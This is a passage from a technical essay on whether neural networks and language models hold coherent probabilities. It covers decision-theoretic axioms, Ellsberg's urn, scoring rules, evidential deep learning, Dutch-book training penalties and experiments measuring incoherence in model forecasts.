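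The last axiom ensures that possibilities can be divided finely enough to measure the probability of any event. Suppose an agent regards 1,000 lottery tickets as equally likely to win. If it would rather stake a prize on rain than on 299 of the tickets, but would rather stake it on 301 tickets than on rain, its probability of rain is between 0.299 and 0.301. Lotteries with more tickets narrow this range to a single number. Savage proved that these numbers are additive, and that the agent prefers acts with higher expected utility, where utility measures how much it values a consequence.

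*The Bayesian Way* (Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes, 2025) presents a related system of five axioms. It compares such lottery events to a unit like the centimetre, and its last axiom requires every event to be exactly as likely as some standard event. The three doctors' credal set, in which disease A has a probability between 0.2 and 0.5, breaks this axiom. An agent with that set would rather stake a prize on A than on 199 tickets, and would rather stake it on 501 tickets than on A, but it may have no preference at all between A and 300 tickets.

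Defenders of completeness reply that the agent has to choose anyway, and that its choice reveals which option it prefers. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that indecision differs from indifference even in behaviour, because a small improvement to one option ends indifference but may not end indecision. If the prize is 100 and the agent is indifferent between A and 300 tickets, raising the prize on A to 101 should make it prefer A. If the agent is undecided because A could be worth anything from 20 to 50, the extra 1 makes no difference. Completeness rules out this kind of indecision, so someone who thinks the evidence can justify it has a reason to reject the axiom.

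### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described choices that many people make and that seem to break the sure-thing principle. An urn holds 90 marbles. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one marble, and each bet pays 1 if it wins.

| Bet | Red | Blue | Yellow | Probability of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "red" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
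| "blue" | 0 | 1 | 0 | between 0 and 2/3 |
| "red or yellow" | 1 | 0 | 1 | between 1/3 and 1 |
| "blue or yellow" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |

Many people prefer betting on "red" to betting on "blue", but also prefer "blue or yellow" to "red or yellow". In both cases they choose the bet with known odds. If they maximise expected value, no single distribution explains both choices, because the first requires red to be more probable than blue and the second requires blue to be more probable than red.

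People who choose this way violate the sure-thing principle. They still satisfy completeness, because they can compare all the bets. "Red" and "blue" both pay 0 if the marble is yellow. Changing that 0 to 1 in both bets turns them into "red or yellow" and "blue or yellow". Under the principle, the payoff on yellow should not affect the preference, because it is the same for both bets in each pair. Anyone who prefers "red" to "blue" should therefore prefer "red or yellow" to "blue or yellow".

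The evidence on how common these choices are is mixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls them a robust feature of many people's responses, but also cites experiments in which they were rarer than researchers usually assume. Their frequency does not show whether they are rational. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein suggest that people make these choices out of a habit from ordinary life, where someone who offers a bet on unknown odds may know more about the odds than they do.

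A stronger argument for the sure-thing principle is that breaking it can cost money. Suppose an agent holds bets on "blue" and on "red or yellow" for the same draw. It pays 0.1 to exchange "blue" for "red", and another 0.1 to exchange "red or yellow" for "blue or yellow". Its bets pay a total of 1 whatever the colour, both before and after the exchanges, so it has paid 0.2 for nothing. But the agent makes this mistake only if it judges each exchange separately. If it considers all its bets together, it can see that the two exchanges leave its total payout unchanged and refuse to pay for them.

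### Weaker axioms

Two well-known theories each give up one of the disputed axioms. Both allow acts whose consequences are lotteries with known odds, so the agent can mix two acts, for example by tossing a coin to decide which act's consequence it receives. The counterpart of the sure-thing principle here is independence, which requires that the agent's preference between two acts stay the same when both are mixed in the same proportion with any third act.

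In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler kept completeness but weakened independence, requiring it only when the third act gives the same consequence in every state. They added an axiom of uncertainty aversion, under which an agent that is indifferent between two acts likes a mixture of them at least as much as either. They proved that an agent that satisfies these axioms and some standard conditions, such as preferring an act that gives better consequences in every state, chooses as if it had a credal set and followed the maximin rule.

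Ellsberg's urn shows why full independence fails for such an agent. A bet on blue and a bet on yellow each have a winning probability between 0 and 2/3, so the agent is indifferent between them. But if a fair coin decides which of the two colours wins, the probability of winning is 1/3 whatever the proportion of blue to yellow, so the agent prefers this mixture to either bet. Mixing a bet with a constant payment provides no such hedge, so the weaker form of independence still holds.

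In 1986, the economist Truman Bewley instead kept independence and dropped completeness. His agent prefers one act to another only if it has a higher expected utility under every distribution in a set, so it has no preference between "red" and "blue". Bewley also assumed inertia, meaning that the agent keeps what it has unless an alternative is better under every distribution. Such an agent could buy only below 0.4 and sell only above 0.6, and it would refuse to pay for either exchange on Ellsberg's urn.

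| Theory | Complete preferences? | Independence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | yes | for mixing with any act | one distribution; highest expected utility |
| Gilboa and Schmeidler | yes | only for mixing with a constant act | a set; highest worst-case expected utility |
| Bewley | no | for mixing with any act | a set; preference only when every distribution agrees |

Preference axioms therefore lead to a single distribution only if the agent accepts both completeness and full independence. Such axioms also describe an agent's choices more directly than its beliefs. In Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory, for example, a wide set of distributions might reflect either great ignorance or great caution.

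### Policies that no other policy beats

In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald arrived at probabilities in a different way, without assuming that the agent can rank every pair of acts. Suppose a clinic tests patients for a disease. The test is positive for 80% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones, and the clinic loses 1 whenever it leaves an ill patient untreated or treats a healthy one.

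| Policy | Expected loss if the patient is ill | Expected loss if healthy | Best if the probability of illness is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never treat | 1 | 0 | at most 0.2 |
| Always treat | 0 | 1 | at least 0.8 |
| Treat after a positive test | 0.2 | 0.2 | between 0.2 and 0.8 |
| Treat after a negative test | 0.8 | 0.8 | never |

Treating after a negative test is inadmissible, which means that some other policy does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. Wald's complete class theorem says that, with finitely many states and mild conditions on the losses, every admissible policy minimises expected loss under some prior distribution. (With infinitely many states, it may be necessary to include limits of such policies.)

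To see why, we can plot each policy as a point whose coordinates are its losses in the two states. Since the clinic can choose between policies at random, the available points form a convex set. An admissible policy lies on the lower-left edge of this set, where a straight line can touch the set without crossing it. The slope of that line gives the prior odds under which the policy is best.

The theorem shows that an agent that avoids wasteful policies behaves as if it had a prior, not that it actually has one. The policy of treating after a positive test is consistent with every prior from 0.2 to 0.8. An agent that has no credence about the disease and minimises its worst expected loss also chooses this policy.

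An observer also cannot separate the prior from the losses. If missing an illness becomes four times as bad and the odds of illness fall to a quarter, the same policies remain best. A trained network with an admissible policy might therefore contain nothing that corresponds to the prior an observer calculates for it.

However, the theorem puts a stronger constraint on decisions an agent makes together. If the agent cares about its total loss, its separate policies form one large policy, and a single prior has to fit all of them. Choices that each fit some prior can still be wasteful in combination if no single prior fits them all.

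### Refusing two good bets

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, used a combination of this kind to argue against credal sets. An agent that cares only about money will be offered two bets, one immediately after the other. One bet is that it will rain tomorrow, and the other is that it will not. Each bet pays 15 if it wins and costs 10 if it loses, so accepting both guarantees a gain of 5. The agent knows in advance that it will be offered both and that its opinion about rain will not change in between.

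If an agent's credence in rain is p, the bet against rain has an expected value of 15 − 25p, which is positive if p is below 0.6. The bet on rain has an expected value of 25p − 10, which is positive if p is above 0.4. An agent with a single credence therefore accepts at least one bet, because every value of p is below 0.6 or above 0.4. But if the agent's credences run from 0.1 to 0.8, the expected value ranges from −5 to 12.5 for the bet against rain and from −7.5 to 10 for the bet on rain. Maximality and E-admissibility, applied to each bet separately, permit the agent to refuse both and get 0, even though accepting both would guarantee 5.

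Elga considers this irrational and argues that rules which forbid it have other faults:

- The agent could bet according to the midpoint of its interval, 0.45. But it would then value a ticket that pays $100 if it rains at exactly $45, and this is as suspiciously precise as a credence of 0.45.
- Refusing the bet against rain could narrow the agent's interval to between 0.6 and 0.8. But then the agent changes its opinion without new evidence, as if putting on a raincoat made rain more likely.
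- The agent could plan to accept the bet on rain if it refuses the bet against it. But when the time comes, the bet on rain has the same possible payoffs as it would if nobody had offered the other bet, and money is all the agent cares about.

The argument did not cover every rule. Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, conceded that an agent that follows maximin and predicts its own later choices avoids the problem. If it has accepted the bet against rain, accepting the bet on rain gives it 5 for certain, while refusing leaves it with a worst expected value of −5, so it will accept. If it has refused the bet against rain, the bet on rain has a worst expected value of −7.5, so it will refuse and get 0. The agent therefore expects 5 from accepting the bet against rain and 0 from refusing it, so it accepts. The erratum also notes a drawback of maximin, which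 sometimes requires an agent to pay to avoid relevant information.

Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, makes the related criticism that the original argument assigns a value to the bet against rain without considering what the agent will do about the bet on rain. He shows that at least one rule for credal sets satisfies a slightly weaker version of Elga's principle, though the most permissive rules still violate it. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reject Elga's principle itself as too strong and argue that an agent with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of choices.

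Refusing both bets does seem to be a mistake, but a smaller one than accepting a Dutch book, because the agent forgoes a gain but ends up no poorer. Engineers can also prevent it by having the system choose a plan for the whole sequence of bets. Maximality then rules out refusing both, since accepting both is better by 5 under every distribution. Elga objects that an agent that cares only about money has no reason to keep to a plan. This is a serious objection to a theory of rational choice, but engineers can build a system that keeps to its plan.

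### A bookmaker who knows more mathematics

All these arguments leave out the time and computation that reasoning takes. If a network gives "8,051 is prime" a credence of 0.2 because it has not found the factors, a bookmaker who has found them can charge it 0.2 for a ticket that pays 1 only if the number is prime, and the network is certain to lose its money. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) credits the philosopher Ellery Eells with the point that de Finetti's standard is implausibly strong for this reason. An agent could meet it only by knowing every logical truth.

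*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposed a weaker standard for reasoners with limited computing power. On each day n, the reasoner sets a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence in a formal language, and anyone may buy or sell shares that are worth 1 if the sentence is true. Meanwhile, a theorem prover slowly adds to a list of proved sentences. A trader is a strategy for responding to each day's prices, and the computing time it needs on day n must grow no faster than some power of n.

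A trader exploits the reasoner if the trader's possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. A gain or loss is possible if it occurs under some assignment of truth values consistent with the sentences proved so far. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader can exploit it. It may still lose money to some traders, and a trader with unlimited computing power might exploit it. The network's loss of 0.2 on 8,051 would not disqualify it, but repeating the same kind of mistake forever might.

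Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable logical inductor exists. For any trader, there are prices at which it makes no trades. Their algorithm combines more and more traders into one as the days pass, and sets prices that this combined trader cannot exploit.

Each main property of logical inductors is proved by describing a trader that would profit if the property failed. For example, the price of every sentence must converge. If a price swung between 0.4 and 0.6 forever, a trader could buy at 0.4, sell at 0.6 and gain 0.2 each time. Similar reasoning shows that the limiting prices are coherent, meaning that they form a probability distribution over the complete theories consistent with everything the prover will ever prove.

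A logical inductor's probabilities also become reasonable well before proofs are found. If no efficient method predicts the late digits of π, the inductor learns to give "the nth digit of π is a 7" a probability close to 0.1 for large n. If an efficient program generates a sequence of theorems, the inductor learns to give each one a probability near 1 by the day the program produces it, even if finding its proof takes far longer.

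These results guarantee little about any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm uses resources inefficiently, has poor bounds on how fast its prices improve, and does not make decisions. An actual network could be incoherent for as long as it is used and still fit the start of a sequence of prices that becomes coherent in the limit.

Logical induction also assumes, as de Finetti did, that the reasoner buys and sells at the same price. Some sentences can be neither proved nor refuted. If a reasoner always bought shares in such a sentence at 0.4 and sold them at 0.6, no trader could make unlimited profits from those trades alone. Limited computing power is therefore a reason to tolerate temporary incoherence, but it does not explain why a reasoner should have a single price.

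## Does training for accurate prediction force probabilities on a model?

Training changes a network's weights to lower a penalty. If the penalty is lowest for answers that obey the probability axioms, the network might learn to give such answers even if Cox's theorem and the betting arguments fail.

### Penalties that reward honest reports

Suppose a forecaster has a credence of p in an event and announces the number x. A scoring rule sets the penalty, which is s(1, x) if the event happens and s(0, x) if it doesn't. The rule is proper if the expected penalty,

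p s(1, x) + (1 − p) s(0, x),

is lowest when x = p and at no other value. (Some writers call this "strictly proper".)

*Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) illustrates this with squared error, where the penalty for announcing probability x is (1 − x)² if the event happens and x² if it doesn't. A forecaster with a credence of 0.6 expects a penalty of 0.24 if it announces 0.6, and 0.2425 if it announces 0.65. Absolute error is not proper, because the same forecaster expects a penalty of 0.48 if it announces 0.6 and 0.47 if it announces 0.65, and it would do best to announce 1.

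If a forecaster announces probability x for an event, its log loss is −ln x if the event happens and −ln(1 − x) if it doesn't. If its credence is p, the derivative of its expected log loss with respect to x is −p/x + (1 − p)/(1 − x), which is negative below x = p and positive above it. Expected log loss is therefore lowest when the forecaster announces its credence, so log loss is proper. With several possible answers, announcing q_i instead of its credences p_i raises the forecaster's expected log loss by Σ p_i ln(p_i/q_i). This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0 only if the two distributions agree.

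Developers usually train language models with log loss. They give the model the start of a text, and its loss is −ln q, where q is the probability it gave to the piece of text that came next. If "rain" follows a certain opening in 60% of texts and "snow" in the other 40%, the model's average loss there is lowest when it outputs 0.6 for "rain" and 0.4 for "snow".

### Accuracy dominance

A forecaster that gives 0.6 to a claim A and 0.6 to its negation has a total squared error of 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, whichever is true. If it gave 0.5 to each, the error would be 0.50 in both cases. The forecaster can therefore work out, without learning anything about A or making any bets, that its credences are less accurate than they could be. In general, if the two credences sum to 1 + 2d, subtracting d from each reduces the total squared error by 2d², whether or not A is true.

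On a graph with the credence in A on one axis and the credence in not-A on the other, the truth is either (1, 0) or (0, 1), and the coherent forecasts lie on the line segment between them. The penalty is the squared distance from the truth. Moving from a point off the segment to the nearest point on it reduces the distance to both ends, so it lowers the penalty whether A is true or false.

Predd and colleagues proved the same for every continuous proper rule and any finite list of events, with the penalties for the separate events added up. An incoherent list of credences always has a coherent rival with a lower total penalty in every possible case. A coherent list has no rival that does at least as well in every case. In the proof, each scoring rule supplies its own measure of distance, D. If f is the incoherent list and g is the coherent list nearest to it, then for every possible list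 of truth values v,

D(v, g) ≤ D(v, f) − D(g, f),

so switching from f to g saves at least D(g, f) whatever happens. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane give conditions under which other strictly proper rules can replace squared error in de Finetti's original version of this argument. According to *Subjective probability, trivalent logics and compound conditionals* (2023), the equivalence also holds for conditional probabilities if the rule is bounded, continuous and strictly proper.

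The coherent rival has a lower penalty, but it need not give more right answers. Suppose a system gives a true claim 0.9 in one wording and 0.05 in another. Replacing both with their average, 0.475, lowers the total squared error from 0.91 to 0.55. But if we count any credence above 0.5 as a "yes", the system goes from one right answer to none. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) reports what happened when a small language model's answers were replaced with the nearest coherent ones. The share of right answers rose from 52.7% to 61.2% on pairs of a claim and its negation, but fell from 50.0% to 46.8% on pairs of wordings.

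### Lindley's theorem

In 1982 the statistician Dennis Lindley studied scoring rules that need not be proper. Goodman, Nguyen and Rogers (1991) set out his assumptions in *On the Scoring Approach to Admissibility of Uncertainty Measures in Expert Systems*. The forecaster reports one number for each event, and the penalties for different events add up. Each penalty changes smoothly with the report and grows as the report moves away from the best value for the event's actual outcome. Lindley concluded that if no other list of reports would give a smaller total penalty whatever happens, a change of scale that depends only on the scoring rule turns the forecaster's reports into probabilities.

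Take cubed error, where the penalty is (1 − x)³ or x³. Setting the derivative of the expected penalty to zero gives

p = x² / (x² + (1 − x)²).

A forecaster with credences of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 in three diseases gets the lowest expected penalty, under those credences, by reporting 0.67, 0.25 and 0.25. No other set of reports can therefore get a lower penalty in every case, even though these sum to 1.17. The formula converts them back into 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, so, as with Cox's theorem, the reported numbers are probabilities only up to a change of scale.

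The philosopher John Norton objects in *Scoring rules* that the accuracy argument is sensitive to the choice of scoring rule, because changing the exponent from 2 to 2.01 or 1.99 undoes the original proof. He is right that a preference for accuracy does not by itself favour additive credences over the cubed-error reports. The objection matters less for trained networks, because developers use log loss and we only want to know its effects.

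Lindley also concluded that belief functions and possibility measures fail a basic test, because some rival always does better. In *The Probability Approach to the Treatment of Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence* (Lindley, 1987), he claimed that probability is the only satisfactory description of uncertainty, and challenged supporters of the alternatives to name anything that probability could not do better. Goodman and colleagues replied that large classes of belief functions pass this test, and that possibility measures are limits of measures that pass it.

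Some belief functions can pass Lindley's test because they are probabilities on another scale. If the penalty for reporting x is (1 − √x)² when an event is true and x when it is false, the best report for an event with probability p is p². The squared probabilities from the example for Cox's theorem (0.25, 0.09 and 0.04 for diseases A, B and C) are then the best reports. Together with masses of 0.30 on "A or B", 0.20 on "A or C" and 0.12 on "B or C", they form a belief function that equals the squared probability of every event. But it contains no information about ignorance that the probabilities lack. A belief function that expresses total ignorance gives 0 to both a claim and its negation. If 0 is also the report for impossible events, this function fails the test, because a change of scale would have to turn 0 into probability 0, and a claim and its negation cannot both have probability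 0.

In the more serious point of their reply, Goodman and colleagues show that if the total penalty is not the sum of the separate penalties, some reports pass the test even though no change of scale turns them into probabilities. Because training losses are almost always sums or averages, this gap in Lindley's argument matters little for networks, much less than what the loss is summed over.

### What the training loss leaves out

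The dominance theorem adds up penalties for logically related answers about the same case. A language model's training loss scores its prediction of each piece of text, given the text before it. The loss does not compare the model's answer to "is it true?" with its answer to "is it false?". If training made both answers match the true frequencies given the same information, they would be coherent anyway. But if training leaves an error in one answer, the loss does nothing to adjust the other so that the two are coherent.

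Even if developers scored the two answers together, there would be little pressure to correct credences that are already nearly coherent. Two credences that sum to 1.02 have a total squared error only 0.0002 higher than the nearest coherent pair, and a network with limited capacity may reduce its loss more by improving something else.

A deeper problem is that predicting text accurately differs from having accurate beliefs about the claims in it. Dragonevskiy imagines a training corpus written in equal parts by two authors, one who always asserts a claim and one who always denies it. Say 80% of the passages in one style come from the author who asserts the claim, and 80% of those in another style come from the author who denies it. A model with the lowest possible log loss gives the claim a probability of 0.8 when someone asks in the first style and 0.2 when someone asks in the second. If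 these were prices for a ticket that pays 1 if the claim is true, a trader could buy one for 0.2, sell one for 0.8 and keep 0.6 either way. More data from the same authors would not remove the gap.

We could reply that the model is not incoherent at all, because style is evidence about the author, and 0.8 and 0.2 are correct probabilities of what each passage will say. Dragonevskiy accepts this and calls the problem a mismatch between simulating the corpus and answering questions. That seems right. The loss pushes the model towards probabilities of words in context, but a user who asks the same question in two styles wants a probability of the claim, which should not depend on the style. (Scientist AI, a proposed kind of system, would be trained to estimate whether claims are true.)

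Later stages of training often reward something other than accurate prediction. Suppose a model gives three answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which match their chances of being right. If a right answer scores 1 point and the model samples its answer from these probabilities, it scores an average of 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38 points. If it always chose the first answer, it would average 0.5. This reward therefore pushes the output distribution towards certainty. Ratings of whole answers, another common source of rewards, need not favour accurate probabilities either.

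The evidence on whether training for accuracy improves coherence is mixed. Dragonevskiy fine-tuned a model with 1.5 billion weights on yes/no questions about facts, using log loss. Accuracy on new facts rose from 55% to 83%, but the model became less coherent about transitive relations, such as one mountain being higher than another. On those questions, the guaranteed loss that a trader could impose on the model rose from 0.004 to 0.020 per unit staked, which is still small. But *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) cites work by Chandak and colleagues in which reinforcement learning on the outcomes of forecasts reduced incoherence, although coherence was not part of the reward.

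### Why no score rewards an honest range

Proper scoring rules create a difficulty for a designer who wants a network to report a range of probabilities. A designer might want a range because, as González-García and colleagues point out, a single predicted distribution leaves uncertainty about the process itself implicit. Training the network to report intervals would require a rule that rewards honest ones, but Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2012) proved in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities* that no strictly proper score for imprecise forecasts is a single real number.

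The core of the argument needs only one event. Suppose a rule is proper for exact credences, and we extend it by choosing two penalties for the interval from 0.2 to 0.6, one for each outcome. Take squared error, and suppose the interval's penalty is 0.36 if the event happens. The exact forecast 0.4 also costs 0.36 in that case, and costs 0.16 if the event doesn't happen. There are two possibilities:

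- If the interval costs 0.16 or more when the event doesn't happen, 0.4 does at least as well in both cases. A forecaster whose honest state is the interval then has no reason to report it instead of 0.4.
- If the interval costs less than 0.16, say 0.12, a forecaster with an exact credence of 0.4 expects 0.216 from reporting the interval and 0.24 from honesty. The rule is no longer proper for exact credences.

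Changing the 0.36 does not help. The penalties of exact forecasts vary continuously from 0 to 1, so some exact forecast always gets the same penalty as the interval in one of the cases. (If the interval's penalty is more than 1 when the event happens, the forecast 0 does better in both cases.) The same argument works for any continuous proper scoring rule.

The philosopher Miriam Schoenfield used results of this kind in *The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences* (2017) to argue that someone who cares only about accuracy cannot be required to have imprecise credences, and that even permitting them is hard to justify. She did not conclude that imprecise credences are irrational. If the evidence sometimes calls for them, rationality involves more than accuracy. Measuring accuracy with a single number also assumes that all forecasts can be ranked in each outcome, and defenders of credal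 sets reject similar demands for a complete ranking elsewhere. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane themselves found a strictly proper rule that uses more than one number, with later scores breaking ties in earlier ones. But rejecting single-number scores is of little use to engineers, because standard training methods need a single number to minimise.

### Evidential deep learning

Second-order distributions have a similar problem. The best-known case is evidential deep learning, which Murat Sensoy and colleagues introduced in 2018 to make a classifier output a measure of its evidence for each class. Suppose the network outputs 7 for disease A, 2 for B and 0 for C. Adding 1 to each gives 8, 3 and 1, the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over the possible probabilities of the three diseases. The mean probabilities are 8/12, 3/12 and 1/12. We can also treat the output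 as a belief function with masses of 7/12 on A, 2/12 on B and 3/12 uncommitted. For a scan unlike anything in the training data, the network should output almost no evidence, which would leave nearly all the mass uncommitted.

The training data contain diagnoses but no correct amounts of evidence, so the network has to learn the amounts from a loss on the diagnoses. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) showed that the losses researchers had proposed do not reward faithful reports of epistemic uncertainty.

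A forecaster thinks a coin's bias, its chance of landing heads, is equally likely to be 1/4 or 3/4. The forecaster could report exactly that, or could falsely claim to know that the coin is fair. One common loss computes the penalty for each bias and averages the results. Under squared error, the honest report has an expected penalty of 0.3125, while the false claim has 0.25. Admitting ignorance therefore raises the expected penalty by 1/16, the variance of the reported bias. If the loss instead averages the biases before computing the penalty, both reports have an expected penalty of 0.25, so minimizing the loss doesn't favor the honest one.

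A forecaster who is unsure of a coin's bias and one who knows that the coin is fair both give heads a probability of 1/2. They expect the same penalty from any given report, so no loss on a single toss can make a different report uniquely best for each of them. A loss on two tosses of the same coin could distinguish them, because they disagree about the probability of two heads. But most training sets for image classifiers contain only one label per image.

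Developers usually add a term to the loss that penalises evidence, to keep the network from overstating it. In a common version, the term is λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the reported distribution from a uniform one. If the classes have true frequencies p_k for some input, average log loss plus this term is lowest when the network reports a Dirichlet distribution with parameters 1 + p_k/λ. The evidence then sums to 1/λ, so the developers' choice of λ determines how much ignorance the network reports. With λ = 0.1, it reports ten examples' worth of evidence whether it was trained on a hundred cases or a million.

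Defenders can reply that the method often works in practice. In *Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications*, Caprio, Manchingal and Cuzzolin (2025) accept that the second-order approach has major pitfalls, including sensitivity to such settings, but they keep a version developed by Charpentier and colleagues. In this version, the evidence for a class is the number of training examples in that class multiplied by an estimate of how typical the new input is of them. This calculation, and not only the loss, gives unfamiliar inputs little evidence. Caprio and colleagues then treat each Dirichlet distribution as a step towards an ordinary prediction, and form a credal set from the predictions of several networks. They report better detection of images from unfamiliar datasets. Their guarantee that the output labels include the right one depends on the true process lying within the credal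 set.

These results support using evidence scores to rank inputs by how unfamiliar they are. A hospital that wants to send the least familiar 5% of scans to a second doctor needs only this ranking. But the criticism is about how much the diagnosis would improve with more data, and a score that ranks scans well may still measure that poorly.

### Announcing how the range will be used

Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, try to get around the impossibility result. In their scheme, the decision-maker first tells the forecaster which rule will turn its range into a single number. The forecaster can use the same rule to settle its indecision, and the result can then be graded with an ordinary proper score.

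One fixed rule is not enough. If the decision-maker always takes the midpoint, the ranges 0.2 to 0.6 and 0.3 to 0.5 both become 0.4 and get the same score. Singh and colleagues therefore choose the rule at random. For example, the decision-maker might use the lower end or the upper end with equal chances. If a forecaster evaluates the lower-end case with its own lower probability of 0.2 and the upper-end case with its own upper probability of 0.6, it does best by reporting both ends honestly.

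This scheme works for a forecaster that already has a range of probabilities and adopts the decision-maker's rule, but it doesn't teach a network to have a range. If the event happens in 40% of cases and we train a network to lower its average penalty under the scheme, the penalty is lowest when the network outputs 0.4 for both ends. The network has no range of its own to evaluate its reports against, only the frequencies in the data.

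### Training against Dutch books

If ordinary training never compares related answers, developers could add a penalty that does. Andrews proposes using the size of the best Dutch book, which is the largest profit that a set of bets against the model can guarantee when the stakes sum to at most 1. Developers would ask the model for its credences in several related claims, and a program would search for those bets. For the system that gave 0.7 to "the claim is supported" and 0.6 to "the claim is not ...", the penalty is (1.3 − 1)/2 = 0.15.

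Developers could compute the penalty without knowing which claims are true, because it depends only on the model's credences and the logical relations between the claims. The penalty is zero exactly when the credences are coherent, so a model with zero penalty would pass any other coherence test on the same answers. Andrews has not trained a model this way, and stresses that coherence does not guarantee good behaviour, since a model could avoid every Dutch book and still have a terrible probability distribution.

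Dragonevskiy's experiments show that penalizing Dutch books can make a model's credences more coherent but can also make training collapse. In one experiment, the model with 1.5 billion weights learned facts while being penalized for Dutch books on two kinds of pairs: a claim and its negation, and the same claim in two question formats. The typical guaranteed loss on negations fell to 0.003 per unit staked, compared with 0.331 for a model trained only on the facts. But two of the four runs collapsed, and the models' accuracy on chains of reasoning fell to chance. Some collapsed models assigned 0.5 to everything, while others gave extreme credences that agreed with one another but had little relation to the truth.

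In a further experiment, Dragonevskiy added squared error on claims of known truth and ran the training ten times.

| Training | Guaranteed loss on negations (median) | Guaranteed loss between formats (mean) | Accuracy on new facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts only | 0.282 | 0.116 | 83.2% |
| Facts and squared error | 0.118 | 0.137 | not given |
| Facts, squared error and Dutch-book penalty | 0.0015 | 0.041 | 84.8% |

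Training with squared error reduced incoherence on negations by more than half, as we might expect from the dominance argument when the loss applies to both a claim and its negation. It did not reduce differences between question formats, but the Dutch-book penalty did. With both penalties, eight of the ten runs were stable. The results also held for a second family of models, but one of four runs collapsed in a model with 7 billion weights. The work has a single author and has not been peer reviewed. Its test questions came from the same templates as the training questions, apart from one new wording of negation. The results are good evidence that developers can train a small model to be coherent on familiar types of question, but not that the coherence extends to ordinary text.

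Checking full coherence over larger sets of claims, like checking logical equivalence, has no known method that is fast in all cases. Dragonevskiy therefore limits the trader to small groups of related claims, so a model could pass every test on these groups and still be incoherent across a larger one.

A Dutch-book penalty does not force a model to use exact probabilities either, because a model can also avoid a guaranteed loss by setting separate buying and selling prices. The range from 0 to 1 always avoids such a loss, so the penalty must be paired with a reward for narrower ranges. Dragonevskiy proposes combining a reward for precision with simulated bettors that profit when the precision is unfounded, and conjectures that the ranges would settle at a width that matches the model's epistemic uncertainty. No experiment has tested this, and the reward for precision would have to avoid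 the problem that makes single-number scores fail for intervals.

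## Do the stated probabilities of language models obey the axioms?

Developers don't usually train language models to make related answers agree, so we have to measure whether the models' probabilities are consistent. In 2024 the cognitive scientists Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths asked GPT-4 for the probabilities of related events and combined its answers into expressions that the axioms require to equal zero, such as p(A) + p(B) − p(A and B) − p(A or B). Ku, Campbell and colleagues report in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) that the results departed from zero systematically, much as they do for people. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and researchers have since tested newer models more thoroughly.

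### Betting against stock forecasts

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) collected 365,100 probability estimates from 15 models. For each of 100 stock-days (a stock on a particular date), they gave the models the stock's previous 60 daily returns, scaled to have a standard deviation of 1, and asked about the next day's return on the same scale. Boundaries at −1, 0 and 1 divide the possible returns into four ranges, and combining the ranges gives 14 events that are neither certain nor impossible. They asked each question in a separate session, so the model's other answers were not in its context.

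The score for each set of answers was the size of the best Dutch book per unit staked, a measure that Andrews had proposed as a training penalty. In one case a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. The two smaller ranges make up the larger one, but their probabilities sum to 0.7833. A bettor can buy a third of a ticket on each smaller range and sell a third of a ticket on the larger one. The payouts cancel, and the bettor keeps (0.8167 − 0.7833)/3 = 0.0111.

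This profit also measures how far the probabilities are from coherence. Raising the two smaller probabilities by 0.0111 and lowering the largest by 0.0111 makes the three coherent, and changing each by less would not be enough. Andrews and Sarkar prove that the profit always equals the smallest sufficient change. If the profit is 0.2, at least one answer must therefore change by 0.2 or more before any probability distribution fits the whole list.

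The most coherent model was OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, with a mean profit of 0.002, of which rounding could account for at most 0.00005. The least coherent was Mistral Small 3.2, with 0.199. Accuracy varied much less, with mean squared errors between 0.197 and 0.216, but the more coherent models also tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.91). We should expect some correlation, because incoherence itself adds to squared error. Several models also had training data from after the dates in the sample, so they may have memorized some of the outcomes.

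Andrews and Sarkar found more incoherence when questions linked several events. When they showed GPT-OSS-120B two stocks and added questions about both returns together, the mean profit rose by 0.0024. A bettor is likely to profit more whenever there are more events to bet on, so they also compared lists of eight questions that differed only in how tightly the events were connected. Profit was higher on the more connected lists, by about 0.001 for two stocks and 0.002 for two days.

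Irrelevant remarks mattered more and could raise the profit about tenfold. The largest increases came when the user mentioned a gut feeling that the probability was around 70% or expressed optimism about the stock. Even a remark that the user had drunk coffee that morning increased incoherence, as did some seemingly useful information, such as a news headline about the company. These results come from one model and one kind of forecast, and other models may react differently.

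### Inferring a hidden cause

The stock questions name every event outright. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven newer models on probabilities that depend on something they had to infer. (The test was designed with Scientist AI in mind, since that proposal combines probabilities in this way.) In one item, several news sources report on whether a textile plant will close. Each source is either careful or careless, and the prompt gives its track record but not its type. If X is "the plant will close" and z is the type of one source, the Gazette, the law of total probability requires

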